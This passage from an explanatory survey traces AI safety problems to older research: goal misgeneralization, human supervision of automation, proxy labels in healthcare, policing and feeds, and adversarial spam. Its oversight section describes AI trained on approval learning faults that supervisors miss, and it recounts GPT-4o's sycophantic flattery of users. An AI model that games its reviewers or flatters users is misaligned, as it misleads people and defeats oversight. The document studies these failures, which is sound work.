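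Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent is pursuing a goal or if it is following fixed rules. In a small grid, the test assigned a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to a path that led competently to the wrong square, and about 7% to a path that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. Laurent Orseau, who had helped devise the delusion box, ran this part of the work.

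This problem may not have been entirely new. Langosco and colleagues accept that it resembles a familiar failure in which image classifiers rely on unreliable features, such as the background. The remedy, training on varied data, was already on the 2016 list of suggestions. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

The best argument for distinguishing the two failures is that fixing one can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world and a separate model of what is good. Improving the world model should make the agent more competent in new settings, but if its model of what is good is biased, it also becomes better at pursuing the wrong thing. The size of the shift is also a poor guide to the danger. Moving a coin is a tiny change, and *How Could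 AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that no general rule links a greater distance between two distributions to a greater risk of catastrophe.

The history of the idea gives some support to people who value problem statements. Safety writers had publicly discussed related worries since at least 2016, and a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others was among the first to make the distinction explicit. Koch and Langosco then independently thought of demonstrating the failure, before a research program called AI Safety Camp brought the team together. Two of the later experiments came from suggestions in forum posts. Merton would have predicted that more than one person would think of the demonstration once the problem had been described, but this leaves open whether anyone outside AI safety would have drawn the distinction.

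### Training for the worst level

The most promising recent remedy is again to plan for the worst case. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives. The usual one maximizes average reward over many randomly varied environments. The alternative minimizes the largest expected regret, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got in that environment.

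In CoinRun, for example, suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of a thousand. An agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so training that only gets close to the best average may never correct this behavior. But the agent's regret in that level could be the entire reward, so a trainer that selects the level with the greatest regret will keep returning to it. Regret also works better here than worst-case reward, which would favor impossible levels where no agent can score.

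The 2025 paper proves that goal misgeneralization can persist when training approximately maximizes average performance, but not when it approximately minimizes worst-case regret. In its experiments, agents in small grid worlds still learned the wrong goal under the usual method. Regret-based methods were more robust, but they did not always find the policy that the theory requires, so the guarantee did not always apply. The guarantee also covers only the environments that the designers allow the trainer to search. The designers have to choose that set, just as Scarf had to choose which demand distributions to guard against, and a change outside it can still produce a capable agent with the wrong goal.

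## Supervising automatic systems in human factors research

A clinic that doubts its diagnostic program will work well on new patients can have a doctor check the results. Most automatic machinery likewise has someone who watches it and takes over when it goes wrong. Since the 1940s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have measured how well people do this job, and have mostly found that they do it badly. Their work addresses many of the same questions as scalable oversight, the problem on the 2016 list that concerns supervising AI systems.

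### The clock test

In the Second World War, British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had obvious reasons to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he studied the problem in the laboratory and published his results in 1948.

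In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a test in which a six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step every second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip. Some watched for an hour or two without a break, while others did two half-hour sessions with a half-hour rest in between.

People who watched without a break missed more skips after the first half hour, and their accuracy did not recover. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of this research with tank crews in mind, puts the initial drop in accuracy at about 10%, followed by a slower decline. A half-hour rest restored performance completely. Telling participants that an aircraft on a second display was entering a danger zone made no difference, but a telephone message urging them to try harder helped a lot.

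Many later experiments found the same decline, but its cause is less clear. A tired observer may fail to see a signal, or may see it as well as before and be less willing to report it. An ideal observer who minds misses and false alarms equally should report a skip when

(chance of seeing this after a skip) ÷ (chance of seeing this after a normal step) > (1 − p) ÷ p

where *p* is the proportion of steps that are skips. In Mackworth's test *p* was 1 in 100, so what the observer saw had to be at least 99 times as likely after a skip as after a normal step. Someone who starts out expecting one skip in ten will be satisfied with a ratio of 9. As they learn how rare skips are, they will report fewer of them without being any less alert.

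*Vigilance and Target Detection* attributes much of the decline in later experiments to this kind of caution, though caution doesn't easily explain why a rest helped Mackworth's participants so much. *Beyond detection rate* points out that researchers who count only detections cannot separate the two causes.

The threshold also depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the required ratio falls from 99 to about 1, and the observer should report anything that looks even slightly more like a skip than a normal step. Somebody who supervises dangerous machinery should therefore raise many false alarms, but people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false.

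### Accidents on the flight deck

In the NASA report *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) asked whether airliners already had too much automation. They gave the example of a device that warned pilots when they were flying too close to the ground. Pilots complained about its false alarms, although crashes into the ground fell sharply after the US Congress required the device in 1974.

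Wiener and Curry took most of their evidence from accidents. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami were busy with a faulty indicator light and didn't notice that the autopilot had disengaged. The plane descended slowly into the Everglades, even though an altitude alert had sounded. A Pan Am jet cruising at 36,000 feet fell 30,000 feet before its crew recovered from a similar failure.

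A small Swift Aire plane crashed in the Pacific after a device meant to keep a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine led them to do so. When an engine lost power, the device automatically adjusted that engine's propeller. A broken hose triggered it on a healthy engine, and the crew then shut down the other engine, which was the only one still driving the plane.

Wiener and Curry knew of no accident that investigators had blamed on lost flying skill. But people who trained pilots had noticed this loss in copilots who left highly automated jets to become captains of older ones. One training manager had doubled the time these copilots spent on training flights. Many pilots seemed to have discovered the problem themselves and regularly switched off the autopilot to stay in practice.

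Wiener and Curry then restated these problems in general terms, so that people in other industries could use them. They also listed questions for research, including how quickly manual skills fade and whether a person who only watches detects failures better or worse than one who is in control. They suspected that moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous. Operators expect very unreliable equipment to fail and become good at handling it, while very reliable equipment seldom requires them to step in. Moderately reliable equipment seems reliable enough to trust, but still fails.

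### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of the problem is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper of about four pages that deals mainly with industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, cited Mackworth as well as Wiener and Curry, so the three belong to one tradition and do not count as separate discoveries. Her contribution was to connect their findings in a single argument about what happens when a designer tries to remove an unreliable operator.

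In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argues that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator can end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, often including the hardest ones, and designers may have given little thought to supporting them.

One task left to the operators of an automated plant is to take over in an emergency, but they get worse at controlling the plant when they no longer do it regularly. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, making the output swing back and forth. An experienced operator who only watches the process for long enough will end up controlling it like an inexperienced one. Taking over also requires more skill than normal operation, because something has usually gone wrong by then.

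Knowledge also fades without use, and operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Manual operators would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

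The operator also has to notice the emergency. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, concluded that people cannot watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to do it. But somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and the operator will not check it carefully if it has worked for a long time. Managers sometimes made operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

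Bainbridge's last argument is that an operator asked to check the computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task." The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person. It also works faster and takes more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable overall, and has no sound basis for doing so if human judgment was not good enough to make those decisions in the first place.

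Bainbridge proposed remedies, most of which have drawbacks. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on simulators, though simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Automatic systems should fail in ways that operators will notice. If people have to follow a computer's decisions in detail, it should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even when this is less efficient. Very fast failures, as in some nuclear reactors, require a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the plant.

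Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) applied her idea to her own profession in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. They use "irony" to mean a solution that makes a problem worse, and apply the term to the field's main remedies of training, procedures, design and more automation.

### Complacency and automation bias

Bainbridge assumed that operators stop checking a machine that seems to work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people flew a simple simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions, steering by hand and managing the fuel. An automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed.

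For some participants, the routine detected a constant proportion of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the proportion switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant rate were substantially worse than the others at catching malfunctions the routine missed. The changes seem to have kept the others from coming to trust the routine.

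Participants caught the failures very well when watching the systems was their only task, however reliable the routine was, but did badly when other work competed for their attention. Mackworth measured a different weakness, because his participants had only the clock to watch and still missed skips. Supervisors can therefore miss problems when they have too little to do as well as when they have too much.

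Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments that followed. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. They linked it to automation bias, a tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. This bias leads people to miss problems the machine has not flagged and to act on wrong advice.

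One accident Wiener and Curry describe resembles the second kind of mistake. A crew taking off from Denver got a false warning that the plane was about to stall. The plane's speed and nose angle were normal, but the crew abandoned the takeoff and ran off the end of the runway. Wiener and Curry thought the crew probably had little choice, which shows how hard it can be to tell bias from reasonable caution.

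According to Parasuraman and Manzey, neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and it affects teams as well as individuals. This weakens the case for two obvious remedies, warning the supervisor and adding a second supervisor. The simulator practice Bainbridge suggested might preserve an operator's skill, but the operator still has to notice when that skill is needed.

### Doctors who worked with AI

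Researchers recently tested the claim about lost skill by studying doctors who use AI in colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors did without the tool once they had become used to it, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

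Four Polish centers introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. Afterward it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool's introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

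Other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the most worrying growths, hardly changed, so even if the doctors did lose skill, there is no sign that they missed more of these.

The researchers did not assign doctors at random to work with or without AI, so something else could have changed over the same months. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation and differences between patients. Commenting in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), the computer scientist Venet Osmani also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Workload is one possible explanation, since the study includes 1,382 colonoscopies from the later period, counting those done with AI, and 795 from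 the earlier one.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal with the same title as the study, accepted the result but disputed its meaning. They suggested that doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may shift their effort to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They called this skill reallocation and considered it dangerous only if hospitals let the doctors' unaided skills lapse. To prevent that, they proposed regular practice with the AI off. Many pilots were already practising with their automatic systems off by 1980. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori described the study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

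A Norwegian trial has since found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
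|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they were using it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterward than at the start. The researchers had expected the improvement to last, so the AI was also less useful for training than they had hoped.

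The Norwegian result weakens the Polish finding but does not refute it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp runs from 24% lower to 12% higher. The lower end corresponds to a fall in the detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 millimeters, so it would not show a loss limited to those. Bainbridge's claim that unused skills fade is well supported for manual control, but how far it applies to doctors who use AI only on some days is still uncertain.

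### Comparison with scalable oversight

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues approached scalable oversight as a problem in training AI systems, where people can realistically evaluate only a small part of what a system does. They cited neither Mackworth nor Bainbridge. Bainbridge's operator supervises a finished machine while it runs, but someone who reviews an AI system's work faces most of the same difficulties as that operator. Serious errors may be rare, reviewers tend to trust a system after a long run of good work, and the reviewer may be less capable than the system. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post, makes this comparison for AI agents that do office work while a person monitors them.

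People who supervise AI systems may have the advantage of more time. A programmer can spend an hour on a page of code, while a pilot has seconds to respond, and Bainbridge thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not rushed. But this advantage disappears if an AI system produces code faster than anyone can read it.

Bainbridge's operators had once run the plant by hand, so practice could keep them competent, but scalable oversight also includes work that no person could ever do, for which there is no skill to maintain. Her argument about judgment still applies, and so does her proposal that the machine should work in ways people can follow, even if that makes it somewhat less efficient. AI researchers face the same trade-off when they try to make a system's reasoning readable. They also often propose using AI to help people check other AI, which raises her question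 about who notices when the alarm is broken.

Human factors researchers treated this problem as a safety issue. They wrote about plane crashes and nuclear reactors, and Bainbridge expected the difficulty to grow as automation improved. She suggested that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, might require the most spending on training. But Wiener and Curry dismissed the popular fear of tyrannical machines as exaggerated, and neither their paper nor Bainbridge's covers machines that work against their operators.

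Bainbridge discussed machines that model their operators. The engineer W. B. Rouse had suggested that a computer might track operators' eyes to check that they were scanning the instruments properly, or work out what kind of skill they were using and change the display to suit. Such a machine would use its model of the operators to help them. She also noted that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to contain, but this happens whether or not anyone is watching.

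An AI system that learns from its supervisors' approval can develop faults that those particular supervisors tend to miss. Work that only looks right to them earns as much reward as work that is right, so training can favor the errors they overlook. Ofria's digital organisms evolved to pass his test in much this way without understanding it, and a more capable system might reason explicitly about its supervisor. Rest breaks, simulators and better alarms address faults that occur regardless of who is watching. A supervisor who catches nine out of ten randomly planted faults may catch hardly any of those that remain after training, because training has already removed the kinds they can see.

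## Proxy labels in algorithmic fairness and recommender systems

AI systems also learn from stand-ins besides a supervisor's approval. A program that learns from examples needs a right answer for each one, which machine learning researchers call a label. Almost anybody can label which photographs contain cats, but often nobody has recorded the thing the developers care about. Hospitals don't know exactly how much extra care each patient needed, and no police force has a list of every crime in its city. Developers then use a proxy they do have, such as medical bills, arrests or clicks. The program learns to predict the proxy, and people treat its predictions as if they were about what the developers care about.

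During the 2010s, proxy labels caused problems for both researchers in algorithmic fairness, who study how automated decisions treat different groups of people, and engineers of recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts each user sees next.

### Health costs as a proxy for need

American health systems run programs that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complicated illnesses. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide who would benefit most. By industry estimates, they and other payers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products with a large academic hospital's records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

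The software gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims. Patients in the top 3% qualified for the program automatically, and doctors considered whether to enroll other patients above the 55th percentile. The software did not use race. Yet at the cutoff for automatic enrollment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

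The gap came from the label. The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, because sicker people generally cost more. But Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, which makes it harder to get care even with insurance, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system. If one group receives $1,000 of care for each illness and another receives $800, a perfect forecast of costs will give the same score to someone with four illnesses in the first group and someone with five in the second.

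Better cost predictions would not have solved this. Among patients scoring in the top 5%, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059, so the software predicted its label about equally well for both groups. A developer who checked for bias by comparing predicted with actual costs would have found very little bias.

In the study's best-known simulation, removing the disparity raised the share of Black patients among those automatically enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. They used the patients' actual health, which real software would have to predict. In a separate experiment, they trained three new programs on the same data, each with a different label, and looked at the top 3% of scores from each.

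| Label | Black patients in top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients but left it well short of 46.5%. The change also made the program worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a health system that wants to save money.

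Doctors, who had the final say for most patients, corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illnesses would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrollment, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the doctors' judgment.

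The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. The new label reduced the excess of chronic illnesses among Black patients at equal scores by 84%.

### Police records as a proxy for crime

Police departments use predictive policing software to decide where to send patrols. The software learns from police records, which contain only the crimes that police find or that somebody reports. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared Oakland's police records of drug crime with an estimate, based on a national health survey, of where the city's drug users lived. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but the police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighborhoods as elsewhere.

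Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading vendor, on the Oakland records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents for extra policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

They also simulated what would happen if officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. This creates a feedback loop:

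1. Police patrol some neighborhoods heavily and record more of the crime there.
2. The algorithm learns from the records and predicts that those neighborhoods will have the most crime.
3. The department sends extra patrols to them.
4. The patrols find crimes that they would have missed elsewhere.
5. The department adds these crimes to the records, and the algorithm becomes more confident in its prediction.

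Readers of Lum and Isaac's study objected that PredPol used crime reports, not arrests, and did not predict drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data were also crime reports and included incidents that led to no arrest. She and Isaac had chosen drug crime because they could compare the police records with health surveys. The Markup (2021) also notes that the study used no predictions PredPol had made for a real police department. The study is better evidence of what the algorithm does with skewed records than of what happened in any particular city.

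*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop mathematically as an urn with red balls for neighborhood A and black balls for neighborhood B. Each day the department draws a ball, sends its only officer to that neighborhood and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same color. The proportion of black balls is the system's current estimate of B's share of the crime.

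Suppose a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. If *x* is the current proportion of black balls, the chance that the next new ball is black is

0.11*x* ÷ (0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*)) = 11*x* ÷ (10 + *x*)

When half the balls are black, this comes to 52.4%, which is B's true share of the crime. But the result is larger than *x* until *x* reaches 1, so the share of black balls grows, and in the long run the officer goes only to B. If the two crime rates are equal, the system never converges on that answer, and its final estimate depends on the starting records and chance in the early patrols.

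Ensign and colleagues ran a version of this model on data from the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents. The busier district should have received 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

The proposed remedy is to discard some of what the patrols find. If the department sends officers to a neighborhood 90% of the time, it should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover there. In simulations, this brought the estimates close to the true rates, even with PredPol's own algorithm. However, the remedy assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, so it may fail if they stop people more readily in one neighborhood than another.

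### Checking whether a measure is valid

Psychologists and political scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe, such as intelligence or ideology. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought those fields' methods into computer science. They distinguish a construct, which is what one wants to measure, from its operationalization, the procedure used to measure it. Health need is a construct, and next year's medical costs are one way to operationalize it. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in fairness research come from mismatches between the two.

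They recommend testing a measure for reliability and validity before anyone relies on it. A reliable measure gives similar results when the thing it measures hasn't changed. Some American school districts rated teachers by how much their pupils' test scores improved. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

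Validity is harder to establish, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. Content validity, for example, is whether a measure captures everything relevant about the construct and nothing else. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. This leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. Convergent validity is whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement can be misleading, because COMPAS would probably agree with any other score based on arrests.

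Jacobs and Wallach stated the problem in general terms and provided a method, which researchers have since applied to newer systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses it to examine language models that grade other models' answers, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) extends it to evaluations of AI agents. Jacobs and Wallach did not claim to have invented the ideas. They expected social scientists to find them familiar and described their paper as a bridge between disciplines, so the paper is a case of transfer rather than independent recognition.

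Their approach also covers failures that Goodhart's law does not. For example, the hospital's cost label was a poor measure of need even before anyone used it to select patients.

### From clicks to meaningful interactions

Recommender systems have a similar difficulty, because companies want to know what users value but mostly see what users do. In early 2011, YouTube's recommendation team set its algorithm to maximize clicks. According to Business Insider, views surged and the team at first considered this a success. But video makers could get clicks with misleading preview images. Cristos Goodrow of YouTube told WNYC Studios about one that showed a boxer being knocked out, when the video only showed somebody talking about the fight.

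YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared the company's old method to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it. YouTube began to favor videos that people actually watched, and made watch time its main measure of success. By 2019 it wanted to replace watch time too. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was developing a measure of "quality watch time", which might help it demote inappropriate or extreme videos, but had not decided how the measure would work. Similarly, Krcah's jumping creatures found a new loophole after he repaired their score.

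Facebook changed its label in January 2018. Mark Zuckerberg said he wanted people to interact more with friends and family and spend less time passively watching videos. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) described the change using internal company documents. Facebook gave a post one point for a like, five for an emotional reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a significant comment or reshare, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other. Before those adjustments, four long comments were worth more than a hundred likes, even if the comments were insults. In an internal note quoted by CNN Business, employees asked how they could choose such weights rigorously in little over a month. Facebook replied that it had done a significant amount of research and tested several versions.

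Facebook had mixed motives for the changes. Fortune (2018) reported that people spent about 5% less time on Facebook afterward, and Zuckerberg presented this as a sacrifice. But the documents show that the company was also worried about a decline in comments and other activity, which the new ranking slowed.

Facebook's researchers soon found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had caused its posts to go from 50% to 80% negative. The head of BuzzFeed complained that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform. The party and BuzzFeed had reasons to blame the algorithm, since it affected their reach. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some political divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed.

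*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an audit of Twitter, provides stronger evidence about ranking. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds in a single random order. The paper appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025.

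The results below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Algorithm's feed compared with most recent tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

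Overall, people liked the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly more, but they liked the political tweets it chose less. Twitter's earlier experiments had found that this kind of ranking made people spend more time on the site, so engagement did not always match what people said they preferred.

Stated preference was an imperfect proxy too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what participants said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the participant's own side. The study also measured reactions only to single tweets, at one point in time. Milli and colleagues cite a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on users' political hostility over up to three months.

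Northwestern University (2026) describes a newer two-month field experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, and a feed that demoted toxic posts and the most prolific posters. The researchers analyzed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform about as much. This suggests that a platform can give up some engagement ranking without making its users unhappy, though enjoyment reported in a survey isn't the same as advertising revenue.

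### Approval as a proxy for a good answer

Chatbot developers also learn from what users click. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

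OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the causes.

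The safeguards failed partly because they used a similar proxy. Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the favorable numbers. The trial and the training both relied on what users liked in the moment, so the trial appeared to confirm that the model had improved. Jacobs and Wallach had described the same problem with arrest-based scores.

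By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. It also decided that behavioral problems should be able to block a release, even when the measurements look good.

### Who chose the proxy and who paid for it

Critics in the fairness literature usually explain these failures by looking at the people involved. Developers of health software chose cost because insurers already recorded it and because the program was partly meant to save money, while sick Black patients went without help. Lum and Isaac add that software can hide responsibility, since a police chief who has to justify sending patrols to a neighborhood can now point to a program that appears scientific and neutral. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) similarly argues that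 people who design an aptitude test for hiring build in their own idea of who suits the job, and that a program trained on past hiring repeats that idea.

AI safety researchers would usually explain the same failures as reward hacking. On this view, the designers' motives matter less than the flaw in the objective and the power of the optimizer.

Imagining a much weaker optimizer helps to compare the explanations. A clerk who ranked patients by last year's bills would probably have favored white patients much as the software did. The policing loop doesn't need a clever algorithm either, since Ensign and colleagues reproduced it with an urn model. In both cases the critics' explanation accounts for more, because the harm came from unequal treatment already in the records, and a search for exploits would have found nothing to fix.

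The safety explanation fits social media feeds better. Nobody at Facebook seems to have wanted angrier politics. The ranking system selected the posts that drew comments from among an enormous supply, and publishers then produced more posts like them. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, gave nearly the same explanation when he told Hagey and Horwitz that any optimization gets exploited in some ways.

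But this doesn't explain why Facebook kept the system after its staff had identified the problem. In 2019 and 2020, they proposed reducing the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for health and civic information, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend it if it noticeably reduced the interactions the company was trying to increase. Most platforms earn money from advertising (ProMarket, 2025), so they have a reason to keep a proxy that holds people's attention even when it harms them.

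The sycophancy episode also fits the safety explanation, since OpenAI had instructed its models not to flatter users and training on approval pushed GPT-4o toward flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, perhaps partly because the people affected were ChatGPT's users, who could see the flattery and complain about it. Patients had no way to compare their risk scores, and it took outside researchers with unusual access to a hospital's data to find the bias.

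These cases differ in how independent they are of AI safety. Lum and Isaac drew on criminology and statistics, and YouTube's engineers learned about clicks from their own users. Obermeyer and colleagues cite Lum and Isaac, so those two studies belong to one tradition. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, a safety research group, funded the Twitter audit, so the audit is not an outside discovery.

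The fairness researchers shared part of the safety framing. They presented biased labels as a danger that grows as more hospitals and police departments adopt the software, but not as one that grows as the software becomes more capable. This difference affects which remedies look sufficient. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that developers can fix a biased label by choosing a better one, and their 84% reduction supports this for software that only makes predictions. A safety researcher would expect the new label to have loopholes too. For instance, if hospitals were paid according to the number of chronic illnesses they recorded, they would have a reason to record more.

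## Adversarial inputs in computer security

Spammers adapt their messages to get past email filters, much as a hospital evaluated by a program might record extra illnesses to earn more money. Security-minded researchers began to study such opponents systematically in 2004. In 2013, two groups with different aims reported within about three months of each other that carefully chosen changes to an input could cause a neural network to make errors. This is probably the closest that separate groups have come to discovering an AI safety problem simultaneously.

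### Spam filters and spammers

A typical spam filter of the early 2000s scored each message by its words and blocked those that scored above a threshold. Each word raised or lowered the score depending on how often it had appeared in spam and in ordinary mail. Spammers soon learned to insert innocent words and to break up suspicious ones with punctuation.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between the filter and the spammer. The spammer gains when a message gets through, but every change has a cost, because a heavily altered message no longer sells the product. The spammer therefore looks for the cheapest changes that bring the message's score below the filter's threshold, and makes none if they would cost more than the message is worth. A filter designed to account for this can estimate how likely it is that an innocent-looking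 message started out as spam.

The test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer could add or replace up to 20 words.

| Spammer's changes | Spam missed by standard filter | Spam missed by filter that expects changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 to 165 | – |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 to 164 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 to 414 | 164 to 229 |

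The lower figures are for filters that treat blocking a legitimate message as 10 times as bad as missing a spam message, and the higher ones for filters that treat it as 1,000 times as bad.

The second filter did well partly because it was built with exact knowledge of how the spammer would choose. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue for more rounds, it never settled down. The words that the spammer had used as camouflage became suspicious, so the spammer dropped them, and then they looked innocent again. Dalvi and colleagues also noted that methods for natural changes in data, which statisticians had studied, would not be enough, because here the change depends on the filter.

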